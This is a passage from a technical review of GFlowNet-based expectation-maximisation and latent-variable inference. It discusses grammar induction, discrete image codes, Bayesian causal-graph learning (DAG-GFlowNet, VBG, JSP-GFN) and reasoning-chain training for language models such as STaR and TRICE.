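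Without the prior, the trees were more varied but didn't necessarily make linguistic sense. The sampler used few different symbols for the upper parts of the tree. Hu and colleagues suggest that high-level rules may be harder to learn because they depend on meaningful low-level symbols, or that modelling common word pairs improves the likelihood more.

A better sampler does not solve this problem either. Marginalisation uses no sampler, and its likelihood varied by only 0.01 between runs, yet its F1 score varied by 7 points. Grammars that predict sentences equally well can therefore have quite different trees. Someone who wanted to know the real structure of English would need evidence beyond the likelihood.

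### A better grammar, with a bound that trusts the sampler

GFlowNet-EM is most useful where exact methods are impractical. Hu and colleagues let the probability of each rule depend on both the symbol it expands and that symbol's parent. An equivalent context-free grammar would need 30² = 900 phrase symbols. Exact parsing time then grows with the fifth power of both sentence length and the number of symbols, instead of the third. The GFlowNet still builds trees the same way.

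The new grammar scored at most 5.46 nats per word, against 5.61 for the best context-free one. If that bound holds, the richer world model is a clear improvement. But Hu and colleagues couldn't compute the true likelihood, so they used the sampler's own estimate of the partition function. They argue that this estimate is a lower bound on the likelihood once the sampler has converged. If it hasn't, the estimate could be too high, and the grammar would look better than it is.

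Elsewhere, the paper uses a safer bound, the ELBO computed over complete construction paths, which on average can't exceed the log-likelihood, however poor the sampler. On a fixed context-free grammar with an exact score of 5.65, this bound came to 5.97 with the paper's best sampler. The gap of 0.32 is twice the improvement reported for the richer grammar, so a safe bound might have been too loose to show any improvement. The richer grammar may well be better, but its score of 5.46 depends on the sampler that helped to train it.

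### What happens without the stabilisers

The threshold matters most. Without it, the grammar tends to collapse, and most of its symbols almost disappear from the posterior. The grammar probably learns to drop the symbols that the sampler rarely picks, as happened to "drought alone" in the harvest example.

Once there is a threshold, its exact value has little effect on the final result. Schedules from 12 down to 6, 8 to 4, 6 to 3 and 4 to 2 all ended between 5.76 and 5.79 nats per word. In this range, lower thresholds, which require a more accurate sampler, took longer and gave no measurable benefit.

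Hu and colleagues also tested the other techniques, both with a fixed grammar and in joint training. The fixed-grammar column below gives the safe bound, which shows how good the sampler is, while the joint-training column gives the exact score of the resulting grammar. They tested only some of the combinations with a fixed grammar.

| Training | Fixed grammar (sampler) | Joint training (grammar) |
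|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 5.97 | 5.70 |
| Without sleep phase | 8.56 | 5.91 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.03 | 6.08 |
| Without MCMC | – | 6.02 |
| Without sub-trajectory loss | – | 5.84 |
| Without exploration | – | 5.70 |

On the fixed grammar, sleep alone scored 6.03, almost as good as the full method's 5.97 (lower is better). Training without sleep gave poor results that varied widely between runs. The GFlowNet losses still did better than an older variational method that minimises the reverse divergence over paths. Plain trajectory balance, without exploration or sleep, scored 9.40, while the variational method scored 13.14.

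In joint training, sleep alone gave one of the worst grammars. Hu and colleagues suggest that the changing reward is hard to model without exploration. This doesn't fit well with the last row, where removing exploration left the likelihood unchanged. A better explanation may be that early dreams look nothing like real data, as in the original wake-sleep algorithm. Hu and colleagues had already trained the fixed grammar, so its dreams resembled real sentences from the start.

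Even the best sampler on the fixed grammar was 0.32 nats per word short of the exact score, so its trees were still some way from the posterior. Ten MCMC steps before the grammar learns from a tree would remove some of that error. The large effect of MCMC suggests that the success of joint training here depended on using the world model's scores to correct the sampler's output, as well as on the sampler itself.

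The paper gives sleep-only joint training an F1 score of 48.41 ± 1.38, which would make it the best method at recovering the linguists' trees. But the run with the tree-shape prior has exactly the same score and spread, so one of the two may be a copying error, and the sleep-only figure is best ignored.

### Why a low loss can hide a missing explanation

The threshold is compared with the average loss along paths that come mostly from the sampler. In the harvest example, suppose the sampler proposes "drought alone" once in a thousand draws instead of once in ten. It gets the proportions of the other two theories right and estimates Z as the sum of their scores, 0.18, so its loss on those two is almost zero. Its loss on "drought alone" is (log(0.18 × 0.001 / 0.02))², or about 22, but it proposes that theory so rarely that this adds only about 0.022 to the average. With a threshold of 3, the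 world model would keep learning, and it would learn that drought alone is almost never to blame.

Exploration makes the omission easier to correct, but the average loss stays well below the threshold. If a tenth of the sampler's choices are random, "drought alone" appears in about 1.4% of training paths, and the average loss rises to about 0.3, a tenth of the threshold. Random visits would soon correct a sampler with only three theories to cover but, as with EB-GFN, they would not soon correct one with billions of trees.

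Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out how much a low loss guarantees. For trajectory balance, their theorem says

KL(q || p) + KL(p || q) ≤ c · √( C · average loss ).

Here q is the sampler's distribution over finished objects and p is the correct one. The quantity c is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute differences between how often the sampler takes each path and how often it should, and is at most 2. Capital C measures coverage, and is large when the paths on which the sampler is most wrong are rare in training, and infinite when one of them never appears.

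In the harvest example, c is about 0.2. Half of the total difference is on the "drought alone" path, which makes up only a thousandth of the sampler's paths, so C is about 500. The theorem then allows a divergence of up to 0.66, and the actual value is 0.47. If C were 1, the same average loss would guarantee a divergence below 0.03, so we can't judge the sampler from its loss without also knowing the coverage. C can't be computed in practice, because it depends on the true posterior.

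The theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover joint training. Hu, Chen and colleagues analyse a related problem where a separate procedure keeps changing the backward policy while the sampler trains. They show that training still converges, up to an error set by the network's limits, if those changes shrink faster than the sampler's learning rate. The world model's updates disturb the sampler's target in a similar way, which suggests that they should also shrink over time. The threshold delays these updates but doesn't make them smaller.

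Other common measures can be even more misleading than the loss. One "accuracy" score compares the average reward of the sampler's output with the average under the correct distribution. Da Silva and colleagues found that provably wrong samplers scored 100%, while samplers trained with ordinary trajectory balance scored between 81% and 97%. They also showed that an error near the start of a path can do more damage than one near the end, because more finished objects depend on it. An average over all the steps of a path doesn't account for this difference.

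Da Silva and colleagues propose a check called flow consistency in subgraphs. It takes a small random set of finished objects and compares the sampler's probabilities with the rewards, after rescaling both to sum to one within the set. The rescaling cancels Z, so there is no need to compute it. Over many such sets, the result had a correlation of 0.99 with the true error in one task and 0.90 in another, and took as little as a thousandth of the computation. GFlowNet-EM could in principle use this check in place of its threshold. However, the check samples its objects from a policy, so it would also miss any explanation that the policy never produces.

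### Discrete codes for images

In the third experiment, the explanation of a handwritten digit is a 4 × 4 grid of code numbers. Each position can take eight values, so there are about 280 trillion possible grids. The sampler, or encoder, turns an image into a grid, and the world model contains a decoder that turns the grid back into an image.

The baseline is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a standard way to learn discrete codes. Its encoder produces a continuous vector for each position and replaces it with the nearest vector from a learned codebook. This replacement has no useful gradient, so training passes the error back to the encoder as if the replacement hadn't happened. The encoder also gives only one grid of codes per image, so it can't express uncertainty about which codes explain the image. A GFlowNet encoder fills in the grid one position at a time, and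 each choice can depend on the image and on earlier choices.

The figures are negative log-likelihoods on MNIST test images, so lower is better. The codebook size is the number of possible values at each position.

| Method | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 86.36 | 80.84 | 82.96 |
| GFlowNet-EM | 74.18 | 70.74 | 70.67 |
| GFlowNet-EM, greedy decoder training | 76.22 | 72.03 | 72.69 |
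| GFlowNet-EM, greedy, learned prior | 78.59 | 70.84 | 71.69 |

GFlowNet-EM did better at every size. Hu and colleagues credit the more flexible posterior, although GFlowNet-EM also trained for far longer. Its greedy version, for example, ran for 250 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the VQ-VAE at the two smaller sizes.

"Greedy" training gives the decoder codes formed by taking the encoder's most probable option at each step. This speeds up training but biases the M-step, since the decoder is no longer trained on the less probable explanations. It made the scores one or two points worse.

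In the last row, the prior over grids is learned together with the rest of the model, whereas a VQ-VAE usually learns its prior in a separate stage afterwards. The learned prior can generate reasonable new digits, while a grid drawn from a uniform prior doesn't decode to anything like a digit.

This experiment had no loss threshold. Training alternated between 400 updates of the sampler and 400 of the world model, which Hu and colleagues found adequate. How much the threshold matters evidently depends on the problem.

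### What the sampler costs

Each GFlowNet-EM run on the context-free grammar took 23 hours on one GPU, compared with 21 hours for the exact baseline. A specialised library later made the exact method eight times faster, which would cut its time to under three hours, so the learned sampler is the slower choice for a context-free grammar. It becomes worthwhile for the richer grammar, where GFlowNet-EM still takes about 23 hours and exact parsing would take orders of magnitude longer. Exact parsing isn't feasible with the tree-shape prior.

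The autoencoder took about three hours to train, or half that with greedy training, compared with 15 minutes for a VQ-VAE. The GFlowNet encoder is slower because it runs once for each position in the grid, and because alternating between the two parts takes more updates in total. Hu and colleagues say they didn't tune the learning rates and schedules extensively, so some of the extra time may be avoidable.

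*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality (2024)* considers GFlowNet-EM as a way to compress the internal representations of neural networks into discrete codes. It calls the method promising but harder to train than an ordinary autoencoder, because no gradient passes from the decoder to the encoder. The encoder is trained only on the score of each finished code, which doesn't indicate how to change the code to improve it. The paper also lists as a drawback that a GFlowNet samples codes in proportion to their reward, since compression needs the single best code. Proportional sampling is the reason to use a GFlowNet in a scientist AI, which has to average over theories.

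### Later uses and alternatives

Hu and colleagues have published code for all three experiments. *Latent Logic Tree Extraction for Event Sequence Explanation from LLMs* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later tested the approach on different data. Its system, LaTee, explains sequences of events, such as the treatments and measurements in a patient's hospital record, with a tree of logical rules about which events lead to which others. A language model serves as the sampler, and a statistical model of event times supplies part of the reward. LaTee adopts both the loss threshold and the forward-looking sub-trajectory loss.

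The task was to predict the last event in each sequence. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions, averaged over three runs. AttNHP is a neural network that predicts events without rules. PPO is a common reinforcement learning method, applied here to the same kind of language model.

| Data | AttNHP | PPO | LaTee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 36.7 | 77.5 | 27.5 |
| Kitchen activities | 67.5 | 77.5 | 55.3 |
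| Stack Overflow badges | 33.3 | 73.3 | 33.5 |

LaTee did best on the first two datasets, where event names carry meaning that a language model can use. Results varied a lot between runs, and LaTee's standard deviation on the hospital records was nearly 9 points. In a separate test with 2,500 possible rules, PPO and ordinary fine-tuning concentrated on about five regions of the rule space, while the GFlowNet spread its samples much more widely.

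Song and colleagues also varied how often training switched between E-steps and M-steps. On synthetic data, the error rate stayed between 67.5% and 70% for all three schedules. More frequent switching made the sampler's loss converge faster and the world model's more slowly. These effects are much milder than the grammar's collapse without a threshold. One likely reason is that LaTee's sampler starts as a pretrained language model, so its first explanations are already plausible, whereas the grammar experiment began with two untrained networks that could not correct each other.

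For images, more recent work has scaled up discrete codes without a GFlowNet. Drolet, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search*, train an encoder that also chooses its codes one at a time. Their method, DAPS, draws several codes for an image and trains the encoder to imitate them, with weights that favour the better ones. In its simplest setting, the weights aim at a blend of the posterior and the current sampler:

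target(z) ∝ ( p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) )^(1/(1+η)) · q_φ(z | x)^(η/(1+η)).

When η is zero, the target is the posterior itself, and the update is the same as in reweighted wake-sleep. A larger η keeps the target closer to the encoder's current distribution, so each step is smaller. DAPS adjusts η automatically so that the weight doesn't all fall on one or two draws.

DAPS works at a much larger scale than the MNIST experiment. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, it reconstructs images better than the quantisation methods in the comparison. Smaller steps also limit how much a few unrepresentative draws can change the encoder. But the encoder learns only from codes it generates itself, so it cannot relearn a good explanation that it has stopped proposing.

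## Causal graphs as theories: when the reward can stay fixed

GFlowNet-EM needed a loss threshold because every update to the grammar changed the sampler's reward. In causal discovery, a theory is a causal graph together with the strengths of its arrows, and this problem can sometimes be avoided. The reward stays fixed if we can average over the strengths exactly, or if the sampler draws them along with the graph, but it changes during training if we fit the strengths separately.

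A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. The arrows may not form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In the simplest kind of model, the linear-Gaussian one, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise:

X_j = Σ_i θ_ij X_i + noise.

The parameter θ_ij is the strength of the arrow from X_i to X_j. Given a graph G and strengths θ, the probability of the data, P(D | G, θ), takes little compute. To score the graph alone, we have to average over all possible strengths:

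P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ.

The three systems below differ mainly in how they handle this integral. All of them sample many graphs instead of looking for the best one, because observations often can't determine the direction of an arrow. "A causes B" and "B causes A" may fit the data equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about which variable to change.

### DAG-GFlowNet: solving the integral exactly

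Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, introduced DAG-GFlowNet, which uses models where the integral has an exact formula. The reward is

R(G) = P(D | G) P(G),

and it never changes, so only the sampler has to learn.

The sampler starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, and a mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop. Every half-built graph is itself a valid theory, so the sampler can stop at any point. This allows a loss on single steps instead of complete paths. For a step that adds an arrow to G and produces G′, the two sides of this equation should match:

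R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P_φ(stop | G) = R(G) · P_φ(G′ | G) · P_φ(stop | G′).

The backward probability P_B is 1/K if G′ has K arrows, since any of them could have been added last. If the equation holds for every step, the sampler draws graphs in proportion to their rewards.

With two variables, there are three possible graphs: no arrow, A → B and B → A. Suppose their rewards are 1, 2 and 2. The sampler should stop at once with probability 1/5 and add each arrow with probability 2/5. After one arrow it has to stop, because a second would close a loop. For the step to A → B, the left side is 2 × 1 × 1/5 and the right side is 1 × 2/5 × 1, so both equal 0.4.

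The loss uses only the ratio of the two rewards, so Z cancels. Adding an arrow into X_j changes only the part of the score for X_j and its parents, so the ratio is quick to compute.

Training can go wrong even with a fixed reward. Deleu found that the two stopping probabilities could both fall towards zero, and the sampler then kept adding arrows until the graph was full, regardless of the rewards. The sampler is forced to stop only at full graphs, which rarely come up in training, so little constrains these probabilities. Taking one of them from a slowly updated copy of the network reduced the problem.

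The main restriction is that the exact formula exists only for some models. It exists for linear-Gaussian models and models of discrete variables, both with a suitable prior over the parameters. It also exists for nonlinear relationships described by Gaussian processes, but not for neural networks.

### VBG: a reward that moves with the fitted strengths

Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, wanted the strengths as well as the graph. Their system, VBG, keeps a Gaussian distribution q(θ | G) over the strengths and uses it to score graphs:

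log R(G) = the average of w · log P(D | G, θ) over θ drawn from q − KL( q(θ | G) || P(θ | G) ) + log P(G).

With w = 1, the first two terms are the evidence lower bound for log P(D | G). The reward then equals DAG-GFlowNet's only if q matches the posterior over strengths, P(θ | G, D), and is otherwise too low. (The paper gives the prior P(θ | G) as the matching case, but the identity requires the posterior.)

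Training alternates between the GFlowNet and q. The GFlowNet trains on the current reward until its loss levels off. The graphs it samples then determine a new q, which changes the reward. In the linear-Gaussian case, the new q has an exact formula. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues compare this loop to EB-GFN.

VBG also uses the same fitted strengths for every graph, leaving out those whose arrows are absent, which can bias the scores. Suppose a farm always applies fertiliser and water in equal amounts, and the yield rises by 2 for each unit of the pair. Three graphs fit this equally well: fertiliser alone with a strength of 2, water alone with a strength of 2, or both with a strength of 1 each.

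If the sampler draws the three graphs equally often and there are plenty of data, VBG's update sets both shared strengths to about 1.33. The one-arrow graphs then predict a rise of 1.33 and the two-arrow graph a rise of 2.67, so all three are wrong by the same amount. If the sampler instead happens to draw the two-arrow graph half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the shared strengths fall to 1.2, and the predictions become 1.2 and 2.4. The two-arrow graph's prediction is now closer to the true rise, so its reward is higher and the sampler will draw it even more often in the next round, although nothing in the data favours that graph over the others.

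Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that sharing the strengths biases the rewards in VBG, and therefore the posteriors over both graphs and strengths. They also set w to 0.1, so each observation counts for a tenth as much when VBG scores a graph. This helped keep the posterior from collapsing to a single estimate, but it makes the sampler's target flatter than the true posterior.

### JSP-GFN: sampling the strengths too

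Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, avoided the integral by making θ part of the theory. Their system, JSP-GFN, builds the graph one arrow at a time, stops, and then draws all the parameters from a Normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the graph. The reward is

R(G, θ) = P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) P(G).

All three factors are formulas that the researchers write down before training, so the reward is fixed again. There is no integral, so the mechanisms can be neural networks. The balance condition has the same form as in DAG-GFlowNet, except that the probability of stopping becomes the probability of stopping and drawing those particular parameters:

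R(G′, θ′) · P_B(G | G′) · P_φ(θ | G) = R(G, θ) · P_φ(G′ | G) · P_φ(θ′ | G′).

In the farm example, JSP-GFN can draw a strength of 2 with a one-arrow graph and strengths near 1 with the two-arrow graph, so it doesn't need a compromise. If the sampler undersamples one of the graphs, that graph's score doesn't change, and a later search can still find it. In the harvest example, by contrast, the world model had learned from the sampler to underweight "drought alone".

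### Checking against every five-node graph

There are 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five nodes, few enough to score them all and add up the scores. Deleu could therefore measure DAG-GFlowNet's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior, which was 0.000005 with three nodes, 0.00002 with four and 0.0005 with five. These errors are tiny, although the error with five nodes is nearly 90 times the error with three. Even with a fixed reward, training only on the sampler's own paths was far less accurate, as in the earlier test on five-variable graphs.

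The JSP-GFN paper compared several methods on 20 small datasets, each with 100 observations from a linear-Gaussian model. The table shows how closely each method's probabilities for individual arrows matched the exact ones. BCD Nets and DiBS are variational methods that don't use a GFlowNet. Bootstrapped GES repeatedly searches for a single best graph, each time on a resampled version of the data.

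| Method | Root-mean-square error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| Bootstrapped GES | 0.263 | 0.635 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC | 0.357 | 0.067 |

JSP-GFN's error was about a thirteenth of VBG's, and the strengths it sampled were far more probable under the exact posterior. The VBG paper also reports that JSP-GFN was more accurate at this size. This is some evidence for fixed rewards, but the two systems differ in other ways too. VBG's shared strengths and its reduced weight on the data would bias its result even if its reward eventually settled.

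The MCMC result is surprisingly poor for such a small problem. One likely reason is that the chain has to change the graph and its strengths together, and a new arrow with a badly chosen strength lowers the score sharply.

### Twenty and fifty variables

With twenty variables, nobody can list all the graphs, so researchers need other checks. One is to plot the logarithm of the sampler's probability for each theory against the logarithm of its reward. For a perfect sampler, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Both DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN came close to that line on 1,000 of their own samples. But Deleu points out that the tested theories come from the sampler itself, so the test can't reveal theories the sampler never draws. The sampler's probability for a graph also has to be estimated, because a graph with 40 arrows can be built in 40!, or about 10^48, different orders.

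A more common check counts the arrows that differ between the sampled graphs and the graph that generated the data. Deleu criticises this measure because it favours methods that draw few arrows. An empty graph would score about 40 in these experiments, a fairly good score for a method that has learned nothing. Deleu also objects that a method that always returned the true graph would score a perfect 0, even if there were too little data to justify such certainty.

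The two papers report conflicting results about which system is better with 20 variables. In the JSP-GFN paper, JSP-GFN predicted new data better than any other method on linear models, including VBG, and was competitive on nonlinear ones. In the VBG paper, VBG beat JSP-GFN on every measure with 20 variables, and JSP-GFN also did poorly with 50. The experiments used different data. The JSP-GFN paper drew causal strengths from a standard Normal distribution, so many were close to zero, while the VBG paper used only strengths between 0.5 and 2 in size, positive or negative. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues speculate that these larger strengths made the data values larger and JSP-GFN's training unstable.

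The experiments don't strongly support VBG either. VBG's results with 50 variables were mixed, and bootstrapped GES, which has no learned sampler, predicted new data best at every size. DAG-GFlowNet was still competitive with other methods at 50 variables, but its results varied more between datasets, partly because its network seemed to underfit.

### Proteins and genes

All three systems have been tried on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. Biologists have a 17-arrow reference graph for these proteins, though it may be neither complete nor correct. Deleu and colleagues first gave DAG-GFlowNet 853 observations of undisturbed cells. It scored 0.541 for ranking true arrows above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Every method also had more missing or wrong arrows on average than an empty graph, which would have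 17. The best method averaged 18.1, and DAG-GFlowNet averaged 22.9.

DAG-GFlowNet's samples did at least cover many different causal graphs, including groups that can't be told apart using the data. By contrast, 1,000 graphs from BCD Nets included only two distinct ones.

The results improved with 5,400 observations that included experiments on the cells. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700 and MCMC scored 0.665. An earlier study that computed the arrow probabilities exactly had scored 0.816. The reward in this test was an exact formula, so much of the gap probably comes from the sampler. VBG, tested on 854 observations, was competitive with other methods but no better.

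Deleu and colleagues tested JSP-GFN on 4,200 observations of the same proteins and on 2,628 observations of 61 genes, with neural networks as the mechanisms. The figures are negative log-likelihoods on new data, so lower is better.

| Data | Best MCMC method | JSP-GFN |
|---|---|---|
| 11 proteins | 25,780 | 26,790 |
| 61 genes | 1,073,000 | 265,100 |

JSP-GFN did slightly worse than MCMC on the small problem and much better on the large one, where MCMC has far more theories to search. On the protein data, the slope between JSP-GFN's log-probabilities and log-rewards was not close to 1. The slope was much closer to 1 with a random subset of 100 observations, so the additional data made the posterior harder to match.

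### What a fixed reward costs

More data make the sampler harder to train. If one graph's log-likelihood is 0.1 higher than another's on each observation, its reward is about 22,000 times as high after 100 observations and about 10^182 times as high after 4,200. The network has to reproduce such ratios from one arrow to the next. Machine learning engineers normally rescale such large numbers, but dividing the log-rewards by a constant changes the distribution that the sampler learns. Deleu suggests starting with flattened rewards and gradually restoring them during training. VBG's weight of 0.1 also flattens the data's part of the reward, but VBG never restores it.

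Including the parameters also makes a theory much larger. In the nonlinear experiments with 20 variables, JSP-GFN had to sample 2,220 parameters in addition to the graph. The number of parameters can also depend on the graph. For two yes-or-no variables A and B, a graph without an arrow needs two probabilities, but A → B needs three: one for A, and one for B under each value of A.

JSP-GFN draws the parameters from a Normal distribution, which has a single peak, but the posterior for a neural network usually has many. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so a mechanism with five hidden units has 120 equivalent versions. Missing the equivalent versions is harmless, but a distribution with a single peak will also miss parameters that fit the data equally well and make different predictions. Deleu and colleagues suggest using more flexible distributions,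 such as diffusion models.

Scoring a theory on every observation becomes impractical with large datasets and neural mechanisms. JSP-GFN can use a random batch of M observations out of N instead:

estimated log R = log P(θ | G) + log P(G) + (N/M) · Σ log P(x | G, θ), summed over the batch.

Using batches works here because the observations are independent once θ is known. DAG-GFlowNet and VBG can't use them, because averaging over θ makes the observations depend on one another. The batch estimate is correct on average, and so is the sampler's gradient if the loss is squared. Deleu and colleagues instead used the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors. For that loss, they proved only that the average batch loss is at least as high as the true loss.

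The largest drawback is that someone has to choose the form of the world model by hand. In the simulated tests, the researchers gave JSP-GFN and VBG the true amount of noise in the data. They also assumed that the graph had no loops or hidden variables, although biological systems often contain feedback. A fixed reward keeps the sampler from corrupting the world model, but if the chosen model family is a bad one, the data can't correct that choice.

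### How far the approach has got

The three papers learn graphs of up to 50 variables on simulated data and 61 on biological data. Newer work on GFlowNets still uses causal graphs mainly as a small test with a known answer. Tiapkin and colleagues' 2025 software library includes graph learning and scores it against the exact posterior. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses graphs with five nodes. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents DAG-GFlowNet's fixed reward as the natural choice.

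Other methods simplify the posterior to make the problem easier. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) gives each possible arrow its own independent probability. This scales well but ignores how arrows depend on one another, the same drawback as choosing fungus and drought independently in the harvest example. The paper leaves a joint distribution, which would take more computation, to future work. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) models these dependencies with normalizing flows instead of a GFlowNet and reports results competitive with five other methods.

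A fixed reward could in principle extend to theories in natural language, since a sampler can build a sentence word by word just as it builds a graph arrow by arrow. The likelihood is harder to define, because a theory like "Fertiliser helps only in wet years" doesn't assign a probability to any particular harvest until something translates it into numbers. A language model could do this, and the reward would stay fixed as long as the model did, but training the model on the sampler's theories would change the reward.

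## Language models that learn from their own inferred reasoning

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can propose theories in ordinary language and score them. Several groups have used this to train language models on their own reasoning. In the simplest setting, x is a question, y is its known answer, and the latent variable z is a chain of reasoning that leads from x to y. Questions with answers are much easier to collect than questions with full reasoning, so the model has to infer the chains.

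### The posterior over chains

A model with parameters θ gives each chain a prior p_θ(z | x), the probability of writing z after the question, and a likelihood p_θ(y | x, z), the probability of then giving the known answer. The posterior is

p_θ(z | x, y) = p_θ(z | x) p_θ(y | x, z) / p_θ(y | x).

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all possible chains, which is the partition function again.

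Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, the known answer is "no", and the model can write only three chains.

| Chain | Prior | Probability of "no" | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 is 7 × 13 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Two-digit numbers ending in 1 are rarely prime | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.5, so the model answers correctly half the time. The E-step draws chains from the posterior. The M-step adjusts θ to raise the average of log p_θ(z | x) + log p_θ(y | x, z) over those chains. If training continued to convergence on this question alone, the posterior would become the new prior, and the model would be right at least 84% of the time.

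The correct factorisation has become more common, but so has the third chain, which is false because five of the nine two-digit numbers ending in 1 are prime. The second chain is true but has almost disappeared. Questions about 31 or 61 would count against the false chain, so whether it stays common depends largely on how varied the training questions are.

### STaR: keep the chains that reach the right answer

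*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies a simple version of this loop to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. Guided by a few worked examples, the model writes a chain and an answer for each training question. STaR discards the chains that end in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model writes the chains for the next round, so the prior over chains changes. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

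If the model gets a question wrong, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks the model for a chain of reasoning that justifies it. It then removes the hint and trains the model on that reasoning as if the model had written it unaided.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

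| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, examples of chains in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. The GSM8K run took 36 rounds without hints and another ten with them. On sums of two numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training on answers alone.

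Progress stops when the model solves no new questions. The final GSM8K model had trained on only 28.7% of the questions, because it had not produced a usable chain of reasoning for the rest.

### TRICE: keep a chain in memory for every question

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) traces STaR's neglect of hard questions to its objective. STaR roughly maximises the probability of a correct answer, p_θ(y | x), whereas EM maximises its logarithm. STaR's gradient for each question is therefore roughly EM's multiplied by p_θ(y | x). Relative to EM, this gives a question the model solves 80% of the time 40 times as much weight as one it solves 2% of the time.

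TRICE stores one chain of thought per question, much as memoised wake-sleep stores programs. At each step, the current model proposes a new chain for a question without seeing the answer. If the new chain reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise TRICE keeps the stored chain and, if it is correct, trains the model on it again.

This is a Metropolis–Hastings rule. Because the proposals come from the prior, the prior cancels out of the acceptance ratio, leaving only the likelihood ratio. TRICE takes the answer from the end of the chain of thought, so each likelihood is 1 or 0. A question that the model solves 2% of the time gets a new chain about once in 50 attempts. Until then, its stored chain can go out of date because the posterior changes with θ.

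Phan and colleagues used a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the question. The scoring model therefore changes, but only through this prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. "Rejection sampling" draws several chains at each step and trains on the correct ones.

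| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE beat STaR on both benchmarks. It also found at least one valid chain for 98.8% of the training questions on each, compared with 91.6% and 80.2% for STaR. But rejection sampling did best on GSM8K, so the memory isn't always worth having. Training on human-written chains reached only 58.6% on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of such training may go toward imitating how people phrase their reasoning.

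### A GFlowNet sampler for a frozen language model

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses separate copies of GPT-J for the reward and the sampler. The first copy stays frozen and supplies the reward, p(z | x) p(y | x, z). The second is trained with a GFlowNet loss to sample the reasoning chain z. It generates each chain one token at a time from left to right, so there is only one way to build a given chain and the backward policy is trivial.

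One of their two reasoning tasks was working out integer sums with a calculator that could evaluate only two numbers at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers, and the researchers started the sampler's replay buffer with 50 correct chains. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct chains | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
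| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The other reasoning task was to decide whether a sentence about a film is objective or subjective. The sampler generates a reason of up to five word-pieces, and the frozen model then gives the label. At test time, the sampler generates ten reasons, and the final label is chosen by a vote among the resulting labels. For this task, the researchers also took one M-step, fine-tuning the scoring model on the sampled reasons.

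| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet, frozen scorer | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then one M-step | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The sampler helped most when there were few labels. The M-step raised the score by about four points with 10 examples and two with 50, but lowered it by more than two with 20. These are averages over three runs. With 50 examples, the full procedure did no better than training on the labels. One M-step is also too few to tell whether errors would build up if the sampler and scorer kept training on each other.

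### Learning from text without questions and answers

STaR and TRICE need questions with known answers. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applied EM to ordinary web text. In its method, BoLT, x is the preceding text, y is the next few sentences, and z is a "latent thought" containing the background knowledge and steps that the writer left out.

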